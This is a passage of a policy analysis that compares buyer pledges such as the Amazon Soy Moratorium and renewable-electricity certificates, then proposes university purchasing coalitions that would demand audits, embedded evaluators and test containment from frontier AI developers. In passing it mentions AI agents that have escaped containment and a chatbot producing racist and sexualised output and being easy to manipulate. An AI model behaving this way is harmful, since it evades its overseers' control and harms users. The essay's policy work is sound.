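This comparison doesn't prove that the moratorium caused the change, because Brazil's government was also creating reserves and punishing illegal clearing at the time, and crop prices fell in the late 2000s. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, separated these causes by simultaneously comparing deforestation before and after 2006, in the Amazon and in the Cerrado (a neighbouring savanna region outside the moratorium), and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy.

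In the Amazon, the annual deforestation rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy-suitable land than on other land. In the Cerrado the same difference was 0.42 points, so something besides the moratorium was probably reducing clearing on soy land in both regions. Subtracting this gives a rough estimate of the moratorium's effect:

0.98 − 0.42 = 0.56 percentage points a year

The full model, which uses all the data and controls for other differences, puts the reduction at 0.66 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.32. That means the moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by about 35% in its first decade and saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000. The moratorium accounts for about a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on that land.

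The traders' threat worked only where somebody could catch offenders. Heilmayr and colleagues found no clear effect in places that the group did not monitor and where farmers had not registered their properties. Where monitoring and registration were both in place, deforestation fell by 1.53 percentage points. The traders therefore depended on satellite data and a property registry that the government had paid for.

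### Did the damage move elsewhere?

A farmer who can't plant on cleared rainforest might clear savanna instead, or buy pasture from a rancher who then clears forest to replace it. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for this displacement and found no sign of it in the Amazon or the nearby Cerrado savanna, though their method couldn't rule out effects farther away.

Villoria's *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* estimates that displacement within Brazil cancels out 43% to 50% of the forest saved by existing and proposed zero-deforestation policies for soy. If the same share applied to the moratorium, the net saving would be about 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, which is still substantial but about half the headline figure.

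Some of the displacement was less harmful. Moffette and Gibbs's *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon* found that the moratorium pushed soy onto already cleared land, mainly pasture, in the less regulated region. Trase, which tracks the trade in farm commodities, reports that for every hectare of pasture that becomes soy in the two regions, at least one hectare of forest becomes pasture. It acknowledges that this doesn't firmly establish causation.

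### Why the traders left

Brazil's forest law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property, but the moratorium banned soy from any newly cleared land. Farmers' groups objected that private companies, under pressure from abroad, were overriding Brazilian law. The Pentagon similarly complained that Anthropic was putting its own limits above those set by elected leaders.

The economic harm to farmers seems to have been small. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium area. Soy farms in the Amazon had only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, less than 1% of the soy area. Some of the researchers work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which defended the moratorium in court, but the team has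 published its data and code.

The opponents won by making the moratorium expensive for traders. A 2024 law in Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, withdrew tax benefits from companies that joined agreements restricting the expansion of farming, with effect from 1 January 2026. The head of the soy growers' association cited a state estimate that companies in the agreement received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year in these benefits, according to Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* (2026). Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026) reported that the main traders' association, whose members include Cargill, Bunge and ADM, announced on 5 January that it was leaving the moratorium.

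A WWF-Brazil analyst told Superinteressante, in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, that the European Union takes about 15% of Brazil's soy, or nearly 26 million tonnes of a 171.5-million-tonne harvest. To keep the traders in the moratorium by replacing their lost tax benefits, European buyers alone would have had to pay about $29 more a tonne, a premium of about 7% at an assumed price of $400. In the leverage condition, the state had raised C, the cost of complying, and such a premium was one way for buyers to offset the increase.

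The traders also faced a competition case. In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened proceedings against two trade associations and about 30 companies. Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* reported that CADE considered it anticompetitive for rival companies to jointly set conditions for buying soy, and ordered the working group to stop its audits and take its documents offline. A federal court suspended the order within days, and in November a Supreme Court judge froze all the disputes over the moratorium. The court's attempt at mediation failed in June 2026.

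Associated Press' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled the moratorium constitutional but also upheld the state laws. Companies may therefore make such an agreement, but states may withdraw tax benefits from those that do. CADE dismissed its case in September and closed it permanently on 7 October. Lefosse Advogados' *Soy Moratorium* (2026) notes that CADE never decided whether the agreement had broken competition law.

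The traders' association welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense. Rausch, Reis and colleagues project that the end of the moratorium will lead to an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million.

### Pledges without a penalty

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large retailers and manufacturers, pledged to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020 in the supply chains for products such as beef, soy, palm oil and paper. It missed the target. Each member had to turn the pledge into its own purchasing rules, and there was no shared blacklist and no penalty for doing nothing. Success was also harder to check because the target was for net deforestation, so newly planted trees could make up for lost forest.

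Rausch and Gibbs found that most corporate promises on deforestation still lack a clear plan or cover too little to make much difference. In the Cerrado, more than half of the forest suitable for soy is not covered by any company's zero-deforestation commitment, according to research by Gollnow and colleagues summarised by TABLE, a forum on food and farming. Most of the traders that left the moratorium still have their own commitments. But without a common rule, a trader can send deforestation-free soy to Europe and sell soy from newly cleared land to less demanding customers.

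Brazil's cattle agreements had clearer rules than the Consumer Goods Forum's pledge but were weakly enforced. Starting in 2009, large meatpackers promised Greenpeace and federal prosecutors that they would not buy from ranches involved in deforestation. Cattle usually pass through two or three farms before slaughter, and the companies checked only the last one. Each company monitored its own suppliers and faced almost no penalty for failing. Greenpeace withdrew from its agreement in 2017 because none of the three remaining companies was complying.

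### Claiming 100% renewable electricity

The Climate Group and CDP, two environmental non-profits, launched the RE100 campaign in 2014. Its members are large companies that promise to use only renewable electricity by 2050 at the latest. Power from every plant mixes in the grid, so members can't trace electricity the way a trader traces soy, and they rely on contracts and certificates instead.

Under a long-term power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, often for 10 to 20 years. The plant's developer can use this contract to get a bank loan for construction. A renewable certificate, by contrast, records that a plant generated one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity, and the owner can sell it separately from the power.

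In a hypothetical example, a grid supplies 1 million MWh a year, 100,000 from an old dam and the rest from gas plants. A company that uses 100,000 MWh a year buys all the dam's renewable energy certificates, one per MWh, at $2 each. For $200,000, it can claim to run on 100% renewable power. But the dam would have run anyway, so the gas plants still generate 900,000 MWh and emissions stay the same.

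If the company instead signs a 15-year contract that gets a new wind farm built, and the wind farm generates 100,000 MWh a year, the gas plants can cut their output to 800,000 MWh. The company claims 100% renewable electricity in both cases, but only the wind farm contract is additional, meaning the wind farm would not exist without it. Even a long-term contract isn't additional if another customer or a government subsidy would have paid for the same wind farm.

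Renewable energy certificates have made corporate progress look better than it is. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Anders Bjørn and colleagues examined 115 companies with climate targets. Once they removed the reductions companies claimed through certificates, the companies' emissions from electricity were no longer falling fast enough to match the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Under stricter rules that took effect in 2024, RE100 generally requires power from plants that opened or were re-equipped within the previous 15 years. This excludes old dams that haven't been re-equipped, but a ten-year-old wind farm still qualifies even if it no longer needs the money.

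Companies also disagree about whether renewable electricity must be generated at the same time as it is used. Suppose a data centre uses 10 MWh every hour, or 240 MWh a day, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that generates 30 MWh an hour for eight hours. The owner can claim 100% renewable electricity because the daily totals match. But the solar farm covers the data centre's use in only eight of the 24 hours, or 33%, and other plants supply it for the remaining 16.

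Google has argued for matching electricity use hour by hour, which would encourage companies to pay for batteries and for plants that run at night. Researchers at Princeton University found in modelling studies that this cuts emissions more than annual matching but costs more. Amazon and Meta have instead backed counting the emissions a project avoids, wherever it is built, since a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid may avoid more emissions than one near the company's own data centre. This argument is reasonable, but estimating avoided emissions requires guessing what would have happened without the project.

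The dispute matters because most large companies report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which has allowed them to match certificates to electricity use over a year. A draft revision, published in October 2025, would require companies to match them hour by hour and to use power from a grid that could deliver it to them, with exemptions for smaller users. The plan was to finish the new rules in 2027.

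### What a buyer pledge needs

In the more successful schemes, outsiders could verify the outcome, and a few companies controlled access to the market or to finance. Suppliers lost money if they refused to comply, and someone was willing to pay for the scheme.

| Scheme | Verifiable outcome | Choke point | Cost to a supplier that fails | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | No soy on newly cleared land, checked by satellite | Traders with 90% of purchases | Loses almost all its buyers | Traders, until they lost tax benefits |
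| Cattle agreements | Only for the last ranch before slaughter | Large meatpackers, though many smaller ones did less | Ranch can often sell through another farm | Each meatpacker |
| Consumer Goods Forum pledge | No common test | None | Usually none | Each member decides |
| Certificates from old plants | Ownership of the certificate | None | Loses a little extra income | Buyer, at a low price |
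| Contract for a new wind farm | A new plant | Bank that wants a guaranteed income | May not get a loan | Buyer, for 10 to 20 years |

### Analysis: an advance purchase commitment for AI safety

AI buyers could try to copy the wind farm contract by using an advance purchase commitment, in which buyers promise to pay for something that doesn't exist yet if it meets a standard they set beforehand. Governments and the Gates Foundation used this method to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The AI scheme described here is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented.

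Suppose a hundred companies promise to spend $10 million each a year, for three years, on models from any developer that passes an independent audit of how it contains its internal tests and protects its models from theft. The commitment is worth $1 billion a year, but much of that is money the developer would have earned anyway. If passing the audit raises its chance of winning the business by 40 percentage points, and it could replace half of any lost sales, the incentive is

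$1 billion × 0.4 × 0.5 = $200 million a year

That could pay for a thorough audit and better security. If the buyers would choose the same developer whatever the audit found, they would create no incentive and would be in the same position as the company that bought the old dam's certificates.

A premium would work better. If the buyers paid 5% extra for models that passed, the developer would earn another $50 million a year that it couldn't get from customers outside the scheme. The premium would also show whether the buyers valued safer development enough to pay for it. If they didn't, campaigners or governments might have to contribute.

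An AI developer's safety commitments would be much harder to verify than pledges on soy. Satellites can photograph fields without farmers' permission, but auditors need the developer's permission to inspect an unreleased model. The contract would need to give the auditor access to internal records and let the buyers, not the developer, choose and pay the auditor. It should also define what counts as passing before anyone signs, for example by requiring the developer to block and log all unauthorised internet traffic from its test systems. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be as hard to check as the Consumer Goods Forum's pledge.

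The moratorium's fixed cut-off date is worth copying. Land cleared after July 2008 could never qualify, so farmers gained nothing by clearing land first and promising to comply later. AI buyers could likewise permanently refuse any model trained after an agreed date without the required protections. Otherwise, a developer could train a model carelessly, win customers, and arrange the audit once they depended on it, much as Microsoft's government customers came to depend on GCC High before its review was finished.

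The grain traders' control over sales is the hardest part of the soy moratorium to copy. Soy farmers had few other buyers, whereas a frontier developer can sell to thousands of companies that never joined the scheme. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the closest equivalent to the grain traders, but their interests conflict, and a joint refusal by the three might attract a competition investigation, as the moratorium did. A purchase commitment that each buyer signs separately would probably carry less legal risk, but a careless developer could still sell to everybody else.

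## Could campaigners organise institutional buyers?

A joint purchasing commitment would need someone to recruit the buyers. Campaigners have tried to influence AI purchases in Washington and at California's public universities. They failed to stop most of the deals they opposed, and they asked for little that would have changed how developers train and test their models.

### The campaign against Grok

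On 28 August 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and about 30 other organisations asked the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to keep Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, out of federal agencies. Most of the groups disliked much of President Trump's programme, but Axios (2025) noted that they based their case on his own "woke AI" order. In *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, Public Citizen listed Grok's racist and antisemitic output, including when it called itself "MechaHitler", and complained that xAI had not released any safety testing. The groups also cited an OMB memorandum under which agencies must stop using an AI system if they can't properly reduce its risks.

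The groups reasonably held OMB to its own rules, but they also wrote that the government should trust no language model until Congress passed strong regulation. An official who accepted that would have had to drop every AI supplier, so the argument gave xAI no particular reason to improve.

In September, GSA did the opposite of what campaigners had asked and agreed to offer Grok to every agency for 42 cents each. More than 20 organisations protested in a second letter on 29 October, as Public Citizen's *Follow Up Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation* reported. By then they could also cite Senate testimony from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, which Public Citizen (2025) took as an admission that Grok's behaviour broke the administration's rules.

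The groups wrote again on 2 February 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children. In Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), they asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how agencies had come to use it, and explain the legal basis for keeping it. They also wanted xAI to disclose all its safety tests and red-teaming results before the government considered Grok again. This demand was the closest to development safety because it covered the developer's own testing.

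OMB had still not told agencies to stop using Grok, and adoption continued. Later that month, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, the Wall Street Journal reported warnings from GSA officials that the model was too compliant and easy to manipulate. The Pentagon approved it for classified work anyway. In March the government's personnel office listed Grok among the tools it was using, and Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks.

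Yet few civilian officials seem to use Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* found more than 400 uses of AI with a named vendor in the government's 2025 inventories. OpenAI's technology accounted for 234 and Grok for three. In April 2026 xAI lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs, reportedly because Grok didn't meet the department's requirements. The letters may have made some officials more cautious, but the people Reuters interviewed mostly thought Grok wasn't good enough.

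The campaigners had little leverage. They weren't customers, so they had no business to withdraw. At 42 cents an agency, even a complete federal ban would have cost xAI almost nothing in immediate sales, although it would have damaged the company's reputation and its hopes of charging more later. The government also wanted the product. Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had promoted Grok to agencies, and OMB answered to the same president.

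### Campus campaigns against OpenAI contracts

Universities are easier for campaigners to reach because students and staff are already inside them. In February 2025, California State University (CSU) announced it would pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities. CSU did not invite other companies to bid, and according to CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026), it did not consult the association that represents its 470,000 students.

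Faculty members organised a petition, *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, and delivered it to the university's leaders in January 2026. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* that more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed by March. They objected that ChatGPT Edu was a general-purpose chatbot not designed for education. Faculty at San Francisco State also criticised the cost, writing in an article published by AAUP, an association of university professors, that their campus was proposing to lay off 50 to 75 professors while CSU paid OpenAI almost $1 million a month.

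CSU renewed the contract in May for $13 million a year over three years. EdSource's *California State University renews controversial systemwide contract with OpenAI* reported that the university was facing $144 million in budget cuts at the time. CSU said that its advisory committee on generative AI had unanimously recommended the renewal and that no other vendor had offered a comparable price. Protests continued, and on 20 October students at San Diego State University, a CSU campus, called for CSU to cancel the contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

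The University of California (UC), a separate ten-campus system, had a better reason to ask about development safety. In November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing models without safeguards. The same week, UC announced a deal to pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year. Faculty leaders had asked the university to delay, but the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026) quoted their chair complaining that educators had too little say in a decision about education. UC's president defended the deal on grounds of privacy, cost and equal access.

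Businesses have formed groups too. The Data & Trust Alliance, whose members are large companies, has published questions to ask vendors of AI hiring tools and a standard for recording where data comes from. These help members avoid biased tools and unreliable data, much as the GovAI Coalition's templates help cities.

No coalition of paying buyers is publicly known to have made safety during development a condition of buying from a frontier AI developer. Some buyers may have done so privately, since companies seldom publish their supplier terms. But a secret condition would lack the publicity that campaigners have relied on in other industries.

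### Which buyers to recruit

A good member of a buyers' coalition spends enough for the developer to notice, can switch to another supplier, cares what campaigners think, and can work with similar institutions. No group of buyers has all four qualities. Comparable spending figures are scarce, so the ratings here are rough judgements.

| Buyer | Spending on AI models | Freedom to choose | Exposure to campaigners | Ability to act together |
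|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Low for each user | High, and some buy without a tender | High, from students and staff | Good within public systems |
| Hospitals | Moderate and probably rising | Limited by medical software and patient-data rules | Moderate, from staff and patients | Good, because many already buy supplies jointly |
| Pension funds | Low as customers, but large as investors | Limited by duties to their members | High for public funds | Good, through joint shareholder campaigns |
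| Cities | Low | Limited by tender rules and budgets | High, because voters elect their leaders | Moderate, since they share terms but buy separately |
| Law firms | High for each lawyer | High, unless a client objects to a tool | Low, except from clients and recruits | Weak, because they compete |
| Insurers | Moderate to high | High | Low | Good at sharing data, but wary of competition law |

Universities are the best place to start. Their staff include people who can read a technical audit, and some have begun to talk about working together. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) quoted a California State University spokesperson who described "initial conversations" with the University of California and the state's community colleges about collaborating on AI. So far these institutions seem most interested in saving money and protecting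 their data.

Hospitals would give a campaign more leverage, because a developer that wants to sell to the medical sector needs their trust. But they may be hard to recruit through their parent universities. UC's agreement with OpenAI, for example, excludes UC's hospitals and clinics.

Voters can put pressure on cities, but discounts give cities a reason to stay with a supplier. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed with GSA to offer government customers its models at half price until the end of 2028. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. A city that left OpenAI over safety would lose the discount, and its council would have to explain the extra cost.

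Pension funds would be more useful as allies than as customers. They can question a listed company's directors and vote on shareholder proposals if their shares carry votes. Law firms and insurers spend more freely than universities, but campaigners have fewer ways to reach them. An insurer might join out of financial self-interest if it covered the losses from a developer's accident.

### How a coalition could work

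Campaigners would have to settle which buyers to include and when members must act. In a hypothetical coalition of 20 universities, all members use the same developer and have contracts that come up for renewal or allow an annual exit. The campaigners leave out universities that are two years into a five-year commitment, because these couldn't carry out a threat in time. To reassure cautious members, nobody has to act until 15 have joined.

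The members demand only that the developer keep independent evaluators inside the company, give them access to its unreleased models, and let them tell customers if it restricts that access. Many of their students care more about energy use, copyright and teaching, but the members leave these out because a developer could satisfy half of a long list and claim success. The campaign against Russell Athletic was effective partly because everyone knew what the company had to do.

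Someone then has to check the answer. The evaluators know whether they still have access, but they may hesitate to accuse the company that grants it. The universities therefore each pay $25,000 a year to a small non-profit, modelled on Electronics Watch, that takes no money from developers. It interviews the evaluators separately and reads their agreement with the developer. The fees total $500,000 a year, which would pay for two or three specialists.

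The deadline depends on when buyers can cancel their contracts. CSU can cancel its OpenAI agreement each year if it gives notice, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. Its contract year appears to start in July. A demand in January with an answer due by March would probably give a university in that position time to find an alternative. If the demand arrived in June, the developer could wait for the contract to renew.

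The threatened consequence has to be something a university president will carry out. Cancelling ChatGPT for 500,000 people in the middle of term would be so disruptive that OpenAI might not believe the threat. A more credible threat would be to stop buying the developer's advanced models and move that spending to an already approved second supplier that had accepted the demand.

Finally, the non-profit publishes each developer's answer and each university's response. It also names members that renewed their contracts despite a refusal, which gives their students grounds to protest. Without this disclosure, a university could join for the good publicity and never act.

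### Demands based on existing promises

Developers have already promised some of what a coalition might ask for. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois will require audits from 2028.

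A developer would give up little by accepting these demands because it already expects to do the work. A buyer would gain a right it doesn't have now. No customer could hold Anthropic to the pause pledge it dropped in February. If a contract had included the pledge, customers could at least have left without paying a penalty. Buyers could write the evaluators' access into their contracts in the same way.

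Under the accord, a developer could also choose a friendly audit firm and give it a narrow task. Buyers could ask for a summary of each audit and require it to cover how the developer contains internal tests and protects model weights. They could also ask developers to complete the Illinois audit in 2027, a year early, and to give buyers a copy wherever they are based.

If a developer would have kept a promise anyway, buyers who write it into a contract change nothing, like the company that bought renewable certificates from an old dam. The contract term matters only if the developer later wants to back out. Even then, a developer under pressure from a rival might accept losing a few universities as customers.

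### One contract in numbers

CSU's agreement is OpenAI's largest with any higher education institution, so it is a generous test of what universities can threaten. CSU pays $13 million a year, and OpenAI's run rate was reportedly near $70 billion in September 2026. One per cent of that is $700 million, and

$700 million ÷ $13 million ≈ 54

About 54 contracts as large as CSU's would therefore make up 1% of OpenAI's run rate, or 31 on the August figure of $40 billion. At the size of UC's contract, 1% of the higher figure would take 583. Even if the roughly 110 universities that dropped Russell Athletic had each paid as much as CSU, they would have supplied only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue.

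In the leverage condition, with the same invented values for Δp and s as before, OpenAI's expected loss from refusing all 54 universities is

$702 million × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ $70 million a year

That could pay for evaluators, audits and better containment of tests, but not for a long delay to a major model. For CSU alone, the expected loss is $1.3 million, which might pay for a few evaluators.

Universities probably matter more to OpenAI for publicity and future customers than for their fees. In the year to June 2026, California State University paid $15 million for up to 500,000 users, or $30 each. The renewed contract covers 675,000 people at about $19 each. A bulk discount explains some of the low price, but OpenAI also gains hundreds of thousands of students who may later ask their employers for ChatGPT.

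The publicity matters to the university too. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reported that CSU's leaders called the partnership "a huge branding opp[ortunity]" in an internal planning document from December 2024. A university that bought a product partly for prestige has more to lose if the supplier becomes an embarrassment.

A refusal by CSU could also influence OpenAI's larger customers. If it led companies that supply 0.5% of the $70 billion run rate to make the same demand, they would back it with $350 million of business, as much as 27 more CSUs would. They might not follow, though. A bank may not care what a university thinks about AI, and it has no reason to if the university's complaint is about cheating in exams.

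### Legal limits

Competition law is the first concern for any group of buyers that agrees to avoid a supplier. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a group boycott. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that when a purchasing group excludes a company, courts should usually look at the effects of the exclusion rather than condemn it automatically, unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Universities that supply 1% of a developer's revenue would be in a fairly strong position under that test.

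Their motive also matters. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected a boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents who wanted equal rights. But in 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. A coalition that asks only for safety evidence is closer to the first case. Negotiating a discount as well might weaken its claim to be acting for the public, although joint purchasing can be legal for other reasons.

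Competitors such as banks and insurers face more legal risk, and even the threat of legal action can drive them out of a coalition. In May 2023, 23 Republican state attorneys general questioned whether the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a group of insurers with climate targets, was breaking competition law. Many of the largest members left within weeks, and the alliance closed the following year, although no court had ruled against it. An AI coalition could reduce the risk by publishing a template contract term and letting each institution decide alone whether to use it, but this would also weaken the threat to the developer.

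Public bodies must also follow procurement law. In the European Union, the criteria for awarding a contract must relate to what the public body is buying. In 2012 the EU's top court applied this rule to a Dutch province that wanted fair-trade coffee. The province could reward bidders for how the coffee was produced, but it could not require them to show that they were socially responsible in general. By analogy, a European city could probably ask how a developer tested the model on offer. It would have more difficulty asking about an unreleased model that it wasn't buying, although much of the danger in development comes from such models.

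American states have more freedom when they act as ordinary customers than when they use their purchases to regulate. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing conduct that Congress had left to a federal agency. In 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on its own harbour clean-up, since the condition concerned a project it was paying for. In 2000 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A state university that wants evidence about the model it uses is in a safer legal position than a state that blacklists every developer whose agents have escaped.

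A lawful campaign can still provoke retaliation. After Trump banned Anthropic, agencies began dropping Claude within days, and FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* reported its quick removal from the personnel office's list of AI tools. Universities depend on federal research money, and in 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard during a dispute over how the university was run. A judge later ruled against the freeze, but other university presidents had already seen how much money a dispute with Washington could put at risk. They might well avoid a coalition that singled out a developer with allies in the White House, so a single demand addressed to every developer would be easier to defend.

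### Objections to buyer campaigns

Safety conditions can favour the largest companies. A $2 million audit would cost OpenAI about 0.003% of its run rate but would take a tenth of the revenue of a developer that earned $20 million. Buyers can avoid most of this disparity by applying the conditions only to companies that train the most capable models. A small firm that builds on somebody else's model would only have to name that model. Established companies could still absorb the cost more easily than a new frontier developer, but a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford an audit.

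Another objection is that buyers who leave a developer because it refuses their demand may end up with a less careful one. When the Treasury stopped using Claude because of Trump's ban, its engineers used OpenAI's and Google's coding tools and tested Grok. California's universities are considering open-weight models, including the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek, because they are cheap and allow data to stay on campus, but the universities would have little leverage over those models' developers. A coalition should decide which supplier its members would switch to before it threatens to leave, and should make the same demand of that supplier. If no other supplier will accept the demand, the members may do better to stay and publish the refusal.

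Critics might also fear that a weak standard would make a dangerous company look respectable. OpenAI could advertise the approval of 20 universities even if the evaluators had examined only a few of its models. The coalition can reduce this risk by refusing to issue a seal, publishing exactly what its verifier checked, and making each finding expire after a year. It can't remove the risk completely, because members that have praised a scheme in public will be reluctant to admit that it doesn't work. Some campaigners would also not want to endorse any developer. For example, Public Citizen's position that the government should trust no language model without new laws would be hard to combine with a list of approved suppliers.

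Campaigners could instead spend their time on legislation, which would bind every developer and protect people who never buy AI. This is a good reason to prioritise a strong bill when it has a realistic chance of passing. But the two kinds of work can help each other. After CSU introduced ChatGPT, state legislators questioned its officials at a hearing, and in February 2026 one of those legislators introduced a bill to require training on any AI product that a campus provides. The bill did not address development safety, but it shows how a contract dispute can reach a legislature. However, developers may point to their contracts and argue that no law is needed.

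The effort required also depends on how ambitious the campaign is. A coalition of 20 universities would take years to organise, whereas a faculty senate can request a single contract term by letter. UC had announced its OpenAI deal but had not finalised the purchasing terms when CalMatters asked for a copy in November 2026, so its faculty may still have had time to request a term.
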